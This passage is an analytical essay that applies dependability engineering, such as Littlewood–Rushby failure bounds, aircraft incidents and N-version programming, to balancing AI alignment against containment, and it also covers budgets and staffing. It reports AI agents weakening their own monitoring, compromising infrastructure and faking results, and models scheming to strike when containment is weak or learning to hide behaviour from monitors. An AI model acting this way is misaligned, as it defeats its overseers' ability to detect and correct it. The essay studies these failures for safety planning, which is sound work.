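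The reactor is safe on any demand where A works, and on every demand if B is perfect. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about that case, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pnp.

The next step is the one that makes the result useful. Learning that B has a fault somewhere gives an engineer no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The first factor is then simply A's pfd, so

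P(system fails) ≤ pfd × pnp.

This step isn't valid for two ordinary programs, because if one fails, the demand is probably a hard one and the other is more likely to fail too. Whether a program is perfect doesn't depend on the particular demand, so hard demands create no such link. The method is pessimistic because it ignores all the demands B would handle properly despite having a fault.

Some causes could still defeat both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby cover these with an extra term C, which makes the bound roughly C + pfd × pnp. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for the pfd and 1 in 100 for the pnp, which gives

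0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002.

Half of this total comes from C, the chance that a shared cause makes both systems fail. British nuclear assessors are reluctant to accept a figure for C below 1 in 100,000, so further work on either system could at most halve the total.

### Containment and alignment as the two channels

Now let containment be A and the model's alignment be B, and count as a demand any occasion on which a misaligned model would do serious harm unless something stopped it. Suppose that containment fails on one such occasion in a hundred, and that there is one chance in ten that the model is dangerously misaligned. The bound is

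0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

A 90 per cent chance that a powerful model has a sound disposition would be a poor reason to release it without safeguards, but combined with safeguards it cuts the remaining risk to a tenth. This is the best quantitative argument for pursuing both approaches, and it doesn't require proof that the model is aligned.

However, the derivation breaks down if the model is scheming. At Sizewell, demands come from outside, when a pump stops or a pipe leaks, and a fault in the secondary system has no influence on when that happens. A scheming model can create the demand itself, and can wait until containment is weak. Knowing that B is imperfect then does change the chance that A will fail. If containment fails half the time on the occasions the model picks, the result is

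0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05,

which is fifty times the earlier figure. It is also five times worse than the figure for containment alone, which looks impossible until one remembers that the 0.01 applied to occasions that the model had not picked.

The bound holds more widely than this suggests, provided the model can't create its own opportunities to cheat undetected. Suppose that customers decide which tasks the coding agent gets, and that containment would miss a fake on 1 per cent of them. At worst, a scheming agent would fake its results on exactly those tasks. Littlewood and Rushby already assume this worst case for an imperfect B, so the chance that any given task ends in an undetected fake is still at most 0.001. The bound no longer holds if the agent can choose its tasks or weaken its own monitoring, as some of OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

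It may be better to exchange the roles and seek perfection in the spending limit rather than the language model. A limit of a few hundred lines of code is a good candidate because it is simple and open to proof, unlike the model. Suppose the agent tries to overspend on one task in 1,000, and the limit has one chance in 100 of containing a fault. The chance of overspending is then at most 1 in 100,000 per task. If the agent turns out to be scheming and tries to overspend on every task, this bound rises only to 1 in 100, because a perfect limit stops deliberate overspending as well as accidental. Littlewood and Rushby analyse a similar design for aircraft, in which a simple monitor that is plausibly perfect watches a complicated system.

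Nobody expects a trained model to be strictly perfect either. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) relax the requirement to quasi-perfection. A system is quasi-perfect if its failure rate is below ε, a number so small that the system would probably never fail in its working life. Allowing quasi-perfection adds at most ε to the bound, so a model that fakes one result in ten million would hardly change the figure of 0.001. It also solves a problem with testing. In the worst case Zhao and colleagues had examined earlier, even an endless run of successful tests gave no extra confidence in perfection, because a program with a very low failure rate would have produced the same run.

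### Two estimates by one assessor

In practice, an assessor doesn't know the two probabilities and has to estimate them, and the estimates are usually linked even when the failures are not. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of assessors who see A fail in testing, start to wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so become less confident in B as well.

The link is likely to be strong in AI, because the same company generally trains the model and builds the containment. Suppose an assessor thinks the company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it is careful, containment fails 0.2 per cent of the time and the model has a 2 per cent chance of being misaligned. If it is careless, the figures are 1.8 and 18 per cent. The averages are still 0.01 and 0.1, but the average of the products is

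(0.002 × 0.02 + 0.018 × 0.18) / 2 ≈ 0.0016,

or about 60 per cent more than the product of the averages.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, work out what an assessor can claim without knowing how the two estimates are linked. In their example, the assessor is 95 per cent confident that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 100,000, and 95 per cent confident that the probability of non-perfection is below 1 in 100. Multiplying these bounds would give 1 in 10 million, but the lowest expected failure rate the assessor can defend is about 1 in 20. This is because the two 5 per cent doubts might be the same doubt, and if it is justified, the system could fail every time.

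The defensible figure is therefore close to the smaller of the two doubts, and the claimed rates hardly affect it. The table applies the formula to a model and its containment.

| Claim about containment | Claim about alignment | Expected failure rate at most |
|---|---|---|
| 98% sure it fails at most 1 time in 100 | 98% sure the chance of misalignment is at most 1 in 10 | 2.1% |
| 98% sure it fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | The same | 2.0% |
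| 99.8% sure it fails at most 1 time in 100 | The same | 0.3% |

Making containment ten times as reliable barely reduces the total here, while cutting the doubt about containment tenfold reduces the total about sevenfold. A laboratory in this position would do better to let outsiders look for mistakes in its reasoning than to add another monitor.

These bounds are very pessimistic, and Littlewood and Povyakalo show how to tighten them. If the assessor in their example is also *certain* that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 and the pnp is below 1 in 10, the defensible figure falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100,000. A reactor engineer with years of records may be able to justify such certainty, but it is hard to see how anyone could for a new model.

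Littlewood and Rushby also report a simpler rule, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent confident of one claim and 90 per cent confident of the other can be 85 per cent confident of their product. The rule holds whether or not the doubts are related, but it does not show how bad things might be in the other 15 per cent of cases.

### What detection gives to repair

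All these figures are for a single demand, and a model in service may meet thousands. If a misaligned model acts on every one of n occasions, and containment misses each act independently with probability 0.01, the probability of at least one harmful success is

0.1 × (1 − 0.99^n).

That assumes the operator blocks each attempt it catches and then lets the model continue. The last column shows the results if the operator instead withdraws the model the first time it catches an attempt.

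| Occasions | Operator only blocks | Operator withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |

If a monitor blocks harmful actions but the model stays in use, the risk rises until it equals the chance that the model was misaligned to begin with, so containment only delays the harm. If people withdraw the model after an alarm, it can make a second attempt only if containment missed the first. Most of a monitor's value over a long period therefore comes from what people do after an alarm. They need to recognise the alarm as a sign of a lasting disposition and replace the model with one that doesn't share it.

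Service also yields far more examples of faults than testing does. If the coding agent fakes one result in ten thousand, a test of 54,000 tasks will contain about five fakes. A year's service with 100 million tasks will contain about 10,000, and a monitor that catches 99 per cent of them will give the developer about 9,900 cases to study. OpenAI's test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope began this way, with an incident that somebody had noticed.

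A developer can use such cases in two ways. It can trace the behaviour to its source, such as a training task with tests that faked results could pass, and repair that. Or it can penalise the model in training whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The second way is quicker, but it can teach the model to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. The developer may then have neither a repair nor a reliable monitor, and the falling number of alarms will look like success. A monitor that has never been used in training gives better evidence of whether the repair worked.

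### Safeguards need repair too

Containment is itself a designed system with faults. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. Two computers were responsible for moving fuel between the tanks. The one that the system rated healthier was in control, but it couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel independently and could raise a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

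The aircraft had a spare computer and an independent monitor, but the same mistaken definition of "healthy" disabled both. Testing each part against its specification would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the specification. Littlewood and Rushby suggest choosing the property to monitor from the safety case rather than the specification. A check on how fuel was distributed among the tanks would have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight.

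A safeguard can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 went through a series of stalls. It had a monitor designed to reset the system if readings showed a roll faster than 40 degrees a second, because a rate that high was considered implausible and taken as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the main displays went blank for a while as the pilots were trying to recover.

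Littlewood and Rushby argue that a miss by such a monitor matters only if the working system has also failed, so even a monitor with a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect greatly reduces the risk. A false alarm can do harm without any other failure. If false alarms do serious harm, they suggest, the chance that the monitor has a fault that causes them may have to be as low as one in a million. A false alarm delays an agent that writes shipping routines by a few minutes, but for an agent that helps to run a power grid, an unnecessary shutdown could be the disaster that the monitor was meant to prevent. Good training is therefore more valuable there than a safeguard that triggers easily.

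### A model that accepts correction

Detection and repair depend on the model letting people carry them out. A developer can try to give the model a disposition to allow this. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 describes the character and values the company hopes to give its Claude models, and it puts a very high priority on not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may openly disagree and refuse to help with something it finds wrong, but it should not use deception, sabotage or escape to resist correction, retraining or shutdown.

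Anthropic's main reason is that its training is imperfect. A model might end up with harmful values or mistaken beliefs without being aware of it, and people need to be able to notice and correct this. Anthropic also argues that nobody can yet verify a model's motives and reasoning well enough to tell justified resistance from unjustified resistance. It therefore wants the priority to hold even when the model is confident in its own judgement. The constitution acknowledges that a model that never resists will also hold back when resisting would be right. Anthropic hopes this drawback is small but accepts that it might not be.

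The constitution describes Claude's good values and its acceptance of oversight as insurance for each other. If training fails to give Claude good values, its acceptance of oversight should keep the damage repairable, and if training fails to make it accept oversight, good values should keep it from doing much harm. In dependability terms, developers use fault prevention to create a disposition that keeps both fault removal and fault tolerance possible.

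Good values and acceptance of correction each guard against failure of the other, but both come from the same training. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, both fail 1 per cent of the time if the failures are independent, and 10 per cent of the time if whatever spoils one also spoils the other. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. There is some reason to hope that the failures are partly independent, because "don't resist correction" is a much narrower target than good values in general, and an auditor can test for breaches of it. The hardest case to test is a model that accepts small corrections but would resist one that threatened something it cared about.

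The disposition can't replace outside controls, but it can make them more dependable. It also gives the developer a simple way to interpret an incident, because if a model trained this way tampers with its monitor, the training has failed.

### Masking a growing problem

Besides concealing a loss of redundancy, fault masking can hide a component's decline. Suppose the coding agent fakes 10,000 results in its first year and the monitor stops 99 per cent of them, so that 100 reach customers. The next version fakes 40,000 in a year, but the operator has improved the monitor, which now stops 99.75 per cent, so 100 again reach customers. Complaints are unchanged, and the managers may conclude that the agent is as good as before. If the monitor then breaks down for a day, about 110 fakes get through, compared with about 27 had the agent been the first version.

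The operator can remedy this with little effort by counting the errors that containment catches as well as those it misses, and treating a rise in caught errors as a fault to repair even when missed errors hold steady. This takes some discipline, because the service looks fine and stopping it costs money. Both fuel computers on the A340 had known faults before take-off, but together they still met the minimum that the rules required for flight.

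Masking also makes a good record hard to interpret. The flight controls of Airbus aircraft, which use diverse programs, have been used extensively, apparently without a critical failure. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this might be because the diversity tolerated the software's failures or because the software hardly ever failed. Similarly, if a laboratory's contained models do no harm for a year, the laboratory can't tell whether the models are aligned or the containment is good, so it doesn't know which of the two it could safely relax.

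### Leaning on the other safeguard

People who trust one safeguard may put less work into the other. Knight and Leveson quote Avižienis, an early advocate of running several versions of a program, as writing in 1984 that engineers might combine versions that had not been through verification and validation, and so "decrease cost while increasing reliability". A laboratory that releases a poorly understood model because it has a monitor in place is likewise using fault tolerance to make up for incomplete fault removal.

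Good alignment can also weaken containment, even if nobody is lazy. With the two-stage monitor described earlier, about half of the alarms that reach human reviewers are real when the agent fakes one result in ten thousand. If better training cuts that rate to one in a million, the reviewers get about 98 real alarms among 10,000 false ones. Their attention may slip because they see a fake only perhaps twice a week and approve nearly everything else. The training was still worth doing, since the total number of fakes fell a hundredfold. But the operator can no longer assume that the reviewers are as good as when it last measured them, and may need to plant fakes regularly to keep them in practice.

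### Eight versions of a battle simulation

Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, tested whether one approach can stand in for the other. They took eight independently written versions of a program that simulated a battle, and applied five techniques to all of them. Two belong to fault tolerance:

- voting among the versions;
- run-time assertions, which are checks that programmers write into a program so that it tests its own state as it runs.

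The other three belong to fault elimination:

- testing;
- code reading, in which people work out from uncommented code what it does;
- static data-flow analysis, which traces how a program passes values from one place to another without running it.

*An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a thesis comparing five techniques, reports that most of the faults were found by just one technique each. A team that dropped any productive technique would therefore have missed faults that the others didn't find. The thesis also concludes that voting among untested versions is no substitute for testing, and that it may improve the chance of a correct result too little for use where reliability matters.

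*An empirical evaluation of six methods to detect faults in software* (Cha and colleagues, 2002) returned to five of the eight versions and added formal inspection, in which a group reviews the code by a set procedure. Voting found the most faults of any method, ahead of testing and inspection, and the three methods largely found different types. This is consistent with the thesis, because a method can find a fault without tolerating it. When three versions give three different answers, the disagreement shows an engineer that there is a fault to look for, but the vote has not produced a correct answer. A tolerance mechanism may therefore be more valuable for finding faults during development than for tolerating them in service. The shop could run two agents' shipping routines against each other before release just to find faults.

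Different methods of finding faults can complement each other surprisingly well. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses an experiment in which 27 students checked the code of two railway signalling programs and 36 others tested them. Each program contained eight planted faults. One of these faults was missed by 94 per cent of the testers but only 15 per cent of the checkers.

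| Methods applied | Faults expected to remain |
|---|---|
| One check | 42.6% |
| One test | 48.3% |
| Two checks | 24.4% |
| Two tests | 30.6% |
| One check and one test | 18.9% |

If the two methods had missed faults independently, 20.6 per cent of the faults would have remained after using each method once. Slightly fewer remained, because faults that were hard for one method to find tended to be easy for the other. Although testing was the weaker method, a check followed by a test found more faults than two checks. Both methods remove faults, and the faults were planted, so the figures don't carry over to alignment and containment. They do show that two methods can do better together in practice than independence would predict, which is rare among separately written programs.

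Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that make several versions fail together. Knight and Leveson's explanation is that the people who write the tests are likely to make the same mistakes that many programmers make. If so, testing is weakest against the faults that voting can't handle.

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* supports the opposite conclusion. Its twenty programs had 61 distinct faults, seven of which occurred in similar form in more than one program, one of them in as many as 14 components. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing found them easily. The two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification. The results are compatible because testing can remove a shared mistake if the testers know the right answer, but fails when they have read the same misleading document as the programmers.

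The second situation is more common in AI, where no complete specification exists. If the people who write a laboratory's alignment tests imagine the same kinds of misbehaviour as the people who design its monitors, both the tests and the monitors will miss any kind that neither group has thought of. Researchers can measure this overlap for faults that they can plant. Sheshadri and colleagues have built 56 models with known hidden behaviours. A developer could audit each model, then run it under the usual monitors, and record which behaviours each method found and which both missed.

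## Dividing money, people and computing power

A laboratory with a fixed budget has less to spend on better training if it pays for monitors. Software engineers debated a similar choice in the 1990s. A customer could buy three ordinary programs and take the majority output, or spend the same money on one very good program, and it wasn't obvious which option would fail less often.

### One good program or three ordinary ones

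Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, favoured developing several versions of a program over spending everything on one, especially where failure is expensive. The argument takes into account the mistakes that separate versions share. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a vote among three versions still cut failures by a factor of about 19, calculated from unrounded figures. A single version is therefore the better investment only if the money saved on the other two can make it more than 19 times as reliable, and Hatton thought that even the best development methods gained less than voting did. Hatton expected the advantage of voting to grow as customers demanded more reliability. The three versions would still need testing, as Shimeall and Leveson's comparison of techniques showed.

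Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, disputed the claim about growth, which assumes that voting helps more as the programs get better. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs one at a time and recalculated the benefit of voting at each step. They then looked at a second experiment, in which Eckhardt and colleagues (1991) ran twenty programs on about 900,000 inputs each. That experiment covered six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures.

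| Programs | Failures per million, one program | Voting cuts failures by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all 27 | 698 | 19 |
| Worst 4 removed | 191 | 7 |
| Worst 9 removed | 70 | 47 |
| Worst 15 removed | 17 | 92 |
| Second experiment, hardest condition | 28,928 | 12 |
| Second hardest | 6,387 | 64 |
| Third hardest | 472 | 3.4 |
| Easiest | 38 | 2.1 |

In the first experiment, voting helps more as the programs improve, though unevenly, but in the second it tends to help less as failures become rarer. The second is weaker evidence about development methods, because the programs were the same in every condition and only their surroundings changed. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. But their modelling found that the dependence between failures could rise or fall, so they don't trust any general rule that diversity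 is the better use of resources. A team would have to measure how its programs' failures are related and then predict how that will change, which is harder.

AI may be closer to the second pattern. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a vote among three good models may give less protection with each new generation of models.

Diversity costs less than writing everything twice, which would add 100 per cent. Powell and colleagues report that fault tolerance added between 42 and 71 per cent to the development cost of one working system, and that another study put the figure at 60 per cent. The 42 to 71 per cent range excludes the requirements, which the team wrote only once, so the overhead on the whole development was smaller. It also stops at system testing, so it excludes maintenance, where a change may have to go into every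 version. A laboratory that rents another developer's model as a reviewer can save even more, because that developer has already paid to train it.

### Why a safeguard should be simple

Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust, and made the budget part of the question. A set of lecture slides based on Sha's work, *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describes two camps. One says not to put all your eggs in one basket, and the other says to "bullet-proof your basket". The slides then make three assumptions: complex software has more bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. A formula that fits the first two is

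R = e^(−kCt/E),

where R is the probability that a program runs for time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Doubling the effort halves the failure rate, and doubling the complexity doubles it.

Suppose that kCt is 1 and the team has 10 units of effort. One program that gets all of it works with probability e^(−0.1), or 0.905. If the team writes three programs instead, each gets a third of the effort and works with probability e^(−0.3), or 0.741. A majority vote among them then gives the right result with probability

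3(0.741)² − 2(0.741)³ = 0.833,

which is worse than the single program, even though the calculation generously assumes that the three fail independently.

Sha's alternative is to keep one complex program and add a fallback that does only what safety requires. Power steering works like this: the driver would like the wheel to turn easily, but what matters is being able to steer at all, so the car keeps a mechanical link for when the power fails. Suppose the main program gets 8 units of effort, and the fallback, a tenth as complex, gets 2. They work with probabilities of 0.882 and 0.951. If they fail independently and the system always switches when the main program fails, the probability that at least one works is

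1 − 0.118 × 0.049 = 0.994.

Some of this gain comes from the switch, not from simplicity. Two equally complex programs with 5 units each would score 0.967 with the same perfect switch. Using the simpler fallback instead cuts the remaining risk from 3.3 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

In practice the switch will miss some failures of the main program. If it detects 90 per cent of them, Sha's arrangement scores 0.983. The arrangement matches the single program even if the switch detects only 20 per cent of failures, whereas the pair of equally complex programs needs 58 per cent. A simple fallback is therefore worth having even when the switch is fairly poor at detecting failures.

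The best division of effort also depends on coverage. With a perfect switch, an even split would be close to the best and would score 0.996. At 90 per cent coverage, a split of about 8 to 2 is near the best, and as coverage falls further, more of the effort should go into the main program. The calculation leaves out the effort of building the switch, which would have to come out of the 10 units. This suggests that a laboratory with poor monitors should put a larger share of its effort into making the AI model sound, while also trying to improve the monitors.

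*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) summarises Sha's answer as that one reliable program is almost always better than three that share the budget. However, this depends on how much effort the formula assumes is needed to lower the failure rate. If halving the failure rate took four times the effort instead of twice, the three programs would score 0.932 against 0.905 for the single one. Much of the disagreement between Hatton and Sha is about how quickly the gains from extra work on one program shrink. A laboratory faces the same question about alignment training, where the first round of work on a bad behaviour may remove most of it and the fifth may remove very little.

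AI monitors probably do not qualify as simple safeguards. In the slides' main example, a student called Joe has to write a program that sorts a list. Joe knows a slow method well but has only an even chance of getting the fast one right. His program can try the fast method and fall back on the slow one if it fails. This works because a few lines of code can confirm that the list is in order and still contains the same items.

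The shop with the coding agent can fall back on its old shipping routine, which is equally simple. But it has no trivial way to check the agent's work, because a model that can tell an honest routine from a fake may be as complex as the agent. Sha's argument therefore supports spending limits and blocked network connections much more strongly than it supports AI monitors.

A developer that already has a capable AI model can turn it into a monitor for a small fraction of what the model cost to build. In the formula, both C and E are large, but most of E is already paid for. That is a good reason to use AI monitors, although a monitor built from the same model as the agent will tend to share the agent's faults.

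### How many people work on each approach

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the most useful public source on how many people work on each area of AI safety. It sorts about 800 links to papers and other work into research agendas and estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on many of those agendas, counting two half-time researchers as one. The last column below translates the agendas into dependability terms, which the review doesn't use.

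| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Closest means |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: adjusting models by optimising their output | More than 500 | Prevention and removal |
| Reverse engineering of models' internal computations | 100–200 | Removal |
| Synthetic data for alignment | 50–150 | Prevention |
| Safeguards: classifiers and monitors around a model in use | 100 or more | Tolerance |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | 10–100 | Tolerance |
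| Control: getting useful work from models presumed hostile | 5–50 | Tolerance |

By these counts, far more people work on avoidance than on tolerance. However, the first row consists largely of teams that turn a raw model into a product, and the training that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. Arb Research qualifies its figure of 500 with the phrase "in some sense". Much of the work in the safeguards row is aimed at people who misuse models, and only some of it would help against a misaligned model. The rows also can't be added together, because one person may belong to several agendas.

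The review also excludes work that belongs to containment, including highly secure data centres, automated cybersecurity, standards and most research on society's resilience. It therefore counts a researcher who writes a paper about monitoring but not an engineer who isolates a training cluster from the internet.

Arb Research estimates that at least twice as many people work on safeguards as on control, yet it lists only six outputs for safeguards and 22 for control. Companies have less reason to publish details of a filter that protects a product, so a count of papers makes control look like the much larger field. Wentworth complains that control gets too much attention, but by Arb's estimate at most a few dozen people work on it.

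Classifications also change from year to year. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the main division used to be between "control" and "understanding", but is now between black-box work, which treats the model as a unit, and white-box work, which looks inside. Iterative alignment and control both count as black-box, so the main headings no longer separate attempts to correct a model from attempts to contain it. Labels can also be a poor guide to a project's approach. For example, Arb Research lists the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research, under control.

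These estimates are also rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. A reader's comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* pointed out that one entry listed papers under titles that didn't exist, apparently invented by a language model. The entry now lists different titles, but the error is a reason to treat the ranges as informed guesses.

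*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts by organisation and estimates about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. A technical total of 600 is hard to reconcile with more than 500 people in iterative alignment alone, unless the two sources define safety work differently. In the comments on the analysis, one reader asked why some categories included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The author explained that the figures for non-technical organisations are based on guesses about what fraction of the staff work on safety.

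The sources agree more closely on the field's size relative to the rest of AI. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* estimates that 1,250 people worldwide did safety research in 2025, while the leading companies employed more than 17,000 people in total. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of five large companies, and less than 1 per cent at one of them. If these figures are even roughly right, moving a small percentage of the companies' other staff into safety would change the totals more than moving everybody from containment to alignment, or the reverse.

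The companies' lists of teams show that they pursue both approaches but not how much they spend on each. Anthropic has separate teams for interpretability, control, character training and safeguards, among others. Google DeepMind's Loss of Control team handles both control and alignment evaluations. Meta describes safety as integrated into its capabilities research, which makes a separate count impossible. OpenAI says it manages risk through alignment, isolated environments, blocking and monitoring, according to Techkoll's *OpenAI publicerar egna mätningar av hur kodningsagenter påverkar AI-forskningen* (2026), a Swedish news report.

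Money is harder to trace than people. Arb Research's review names funders for most agendas but doesn't collect public funding figures, and most of the spending happens inside companies. The review mentions only a few amounts, such as more than $1 million for research on emergent misalignment from the foundation Coefficient Giving, which also paid for the review.

Research agendas also give some indication of the balance. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose areas roughly match the means of dependability, development takes up 14 pages, risk assessment ten, societal resilience six and control four. But the section on development also covers sandboxing and defences against hidden instructions, which belong to containment. Adding up budgets by area would therefore overstate the share of avoidance, even with a classification this close to the engineering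 one.

### What the two approaches compete for

If harm requires both a misaligned model and a failure of containment, and the two probabilities multiply, then halving either one halves the risk, regardless of which is larger. The next dollar is therefore best spent wherever halving the probability costs least, and a laboratory that has neglected one approach will often find cheap improvements there. This rule doesn't hold when most of the risk comes from a cause common to both failures, because spending on either approach alone then achieves little.

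For the same reason, Dung and Mai argue that funders should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the existing ones, even if it fails more often. Suppose a laboratory's current method fails 10 per cent of the time. If the laboratory adds a method that fails 5 per cent of the time, but always in cases where the current one fails too, both will fail together 5 per cent of the time. If it instead adds one that fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the current method, both will fail together only 2 per cent of the time. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, such as ways of training models not to resist shutdown, in case a problem that now looks minor becomes serious.

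Researchers are the resource people mention most often. An expert on training who spends a year building monitors can't spend that year on training. But the two approaches compete for people less than a single headcount suggests, because much of containment is security engineering. A specialist in network isolation probably wouldn't be much help in deciding what to reward in training, so hiring one doesn't take anyone away from alignment.

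Computing power is easier to reassign. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reports a sharp fall in the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by reward), including a two-week pause for the latest models intended for release. Until 6 August, most of the runs on Astra-class models, measured by their share of processors, tested safety and security improvements, so containment displaced other work during those weeks.

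On 7 August OpenAI imposed a second restriction, confining Astra to more secure environments because it might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. In the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had held about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The restriction slowed work on the most dangerous model but did not automatically make processors available for safety research. A laboratory that wants safety research to benefit from such a restriction has to allocate the freed processors to that research deliberately.

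Retraining and auditing a model takes roughly the same computing power however many customers it has, but a monitor uses computing power on every task. If monitoring the coding agent cost five cents a task, it would cost $5 million for 100 million tasks and $500,000 for 10 million. An improvement in training that cost $1 million and prevented as many fakes would be cheaper than monitoring only for the larger service. Frequent releases favour monitoring, because each new model needs another round of audits and may need more corrections, while a good monitor may last for several models.

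The safety tax is the disadvantage that a safeguard imposes on a product. In an extreme example from Dung and Mai, limiting everyone to AI systems as capable as those of 2010 would prevent catastrophe, but people would give up so much that hardly anyone would agree to it. A higher tax gives companies a stronger incentive to go without the safeguard, so a slightly less effective measure that they adopt can do more good than a better one they reject.

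Each approach has its own kind of "alignment tax", or loss of usefulness. Alignment training may make a model refuse useful requests or perform worse at some tasks, and any loss affects every user. Containment leaves the model's abilities alone but adds delays, false alarms and forbidden actions. Operators can adjust containment to the task, for example by holding payments for approval but letting an agent edit a test file freely. Some alignment methods have no net tax. Training on human feedback became standard partly because it makes models follow instructions better, and Arb Research describes a small group, AE Studio, that looks for methods with a "negative alignment tax".

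Containment can also pay for itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists doubts about reliability and security among the main barriers to the use of AI agents, so a company that contains its agents well may sell more of them. It also argues that competitors can share some safety research while giving up little, as Boeing and Airbus do with information about aviation safety. Sharing tests and incident reports leaves each company with more to spend on other safety work. But the document also observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases, the problem is that companies are unwilling to spend what the methods require, and more research on either approach won't fix that.

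Leaders' attention is the hardest of these resources to measure. Over one weekend in September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory. Fortune reported both in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). A leader in that position has to weigh safety against speed before choosing between fault removal and fault tolerance.

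An incident can bring attention to both approaches at once. After the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring, and it also began to require better evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In that case, the approaches competed for resources much less with each other than with the training that OpenAI paused.

### Work that serves both approaches

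Some research serves both fault removal and fault tolerance, and interpretability is the clearest example. Arb Research describes an agenda of 50 to 100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in which researchers look for patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as deception. Auditors can use these patterns to find a fault before release, developers can use them to work out why a model failed, and operators can watch for them while the model is in service. The smaller agenda on lie detectors, with 10 to 50 FTEs, has similar uses.

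An auditor can spend an hour on one suspicious pattern, while a monitor must use little enough computing power to run on every task and raise few enough false alarms that people keep using it. A detector that is too unreliable for blocking actions might still be useful for choosing which transcripts an auditor should read. Interpretability researchers also shift their effort when a method gives disappointing results. Google DeepMind's team published negative results on sparse autoencoders in 2025 and gave them lower priority, although Arb Research estimates that 50 to 100 people across the field work on this and related methods.

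Both approaches can use models with planted faults, records of real incidents and secure places to run tests. Sharing these saves money, but it can give the auditors and the designers of the monitor the same blind spots. To reduce that risk, a laboratory could withhold some of the planted faults from each group and still keep most of the saving.

### When AI does the research

These headcounts leave out AI agents, which now do much of the research work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Arb Research's figures for safety staff carry the note "Not counting the AIs". A safety team with 3 per cent of the staff could therefore have much more or much less than 3 per cent of the research labour, depending on how many agents it can run.

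OpenAI's November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that serves models to users. Containment may need both skills, since it involves watching the system and building the monitor into the software that runs it. The results therefore don't clearly favour either approach.

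AI agents shift the shortage from people towards computing power. In August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By the November report this had risen to $2,400, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. If laboratories get research labour by running AI, safety teams compete with capabilities teams for the same processors, and a generous hiring budget no longer guarantees safety teams a share of the work.

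Human judgement will also become scarcer relative to everything else. Suppose a safety project takes 100 days of human work: 60 writing code and running experiments, and 40 deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If agents take over the 60 days of coding and experiments, the same team can do two and a half times as many projects. If agents can take over 90 days, the team can do ten times as many. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. In its September data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

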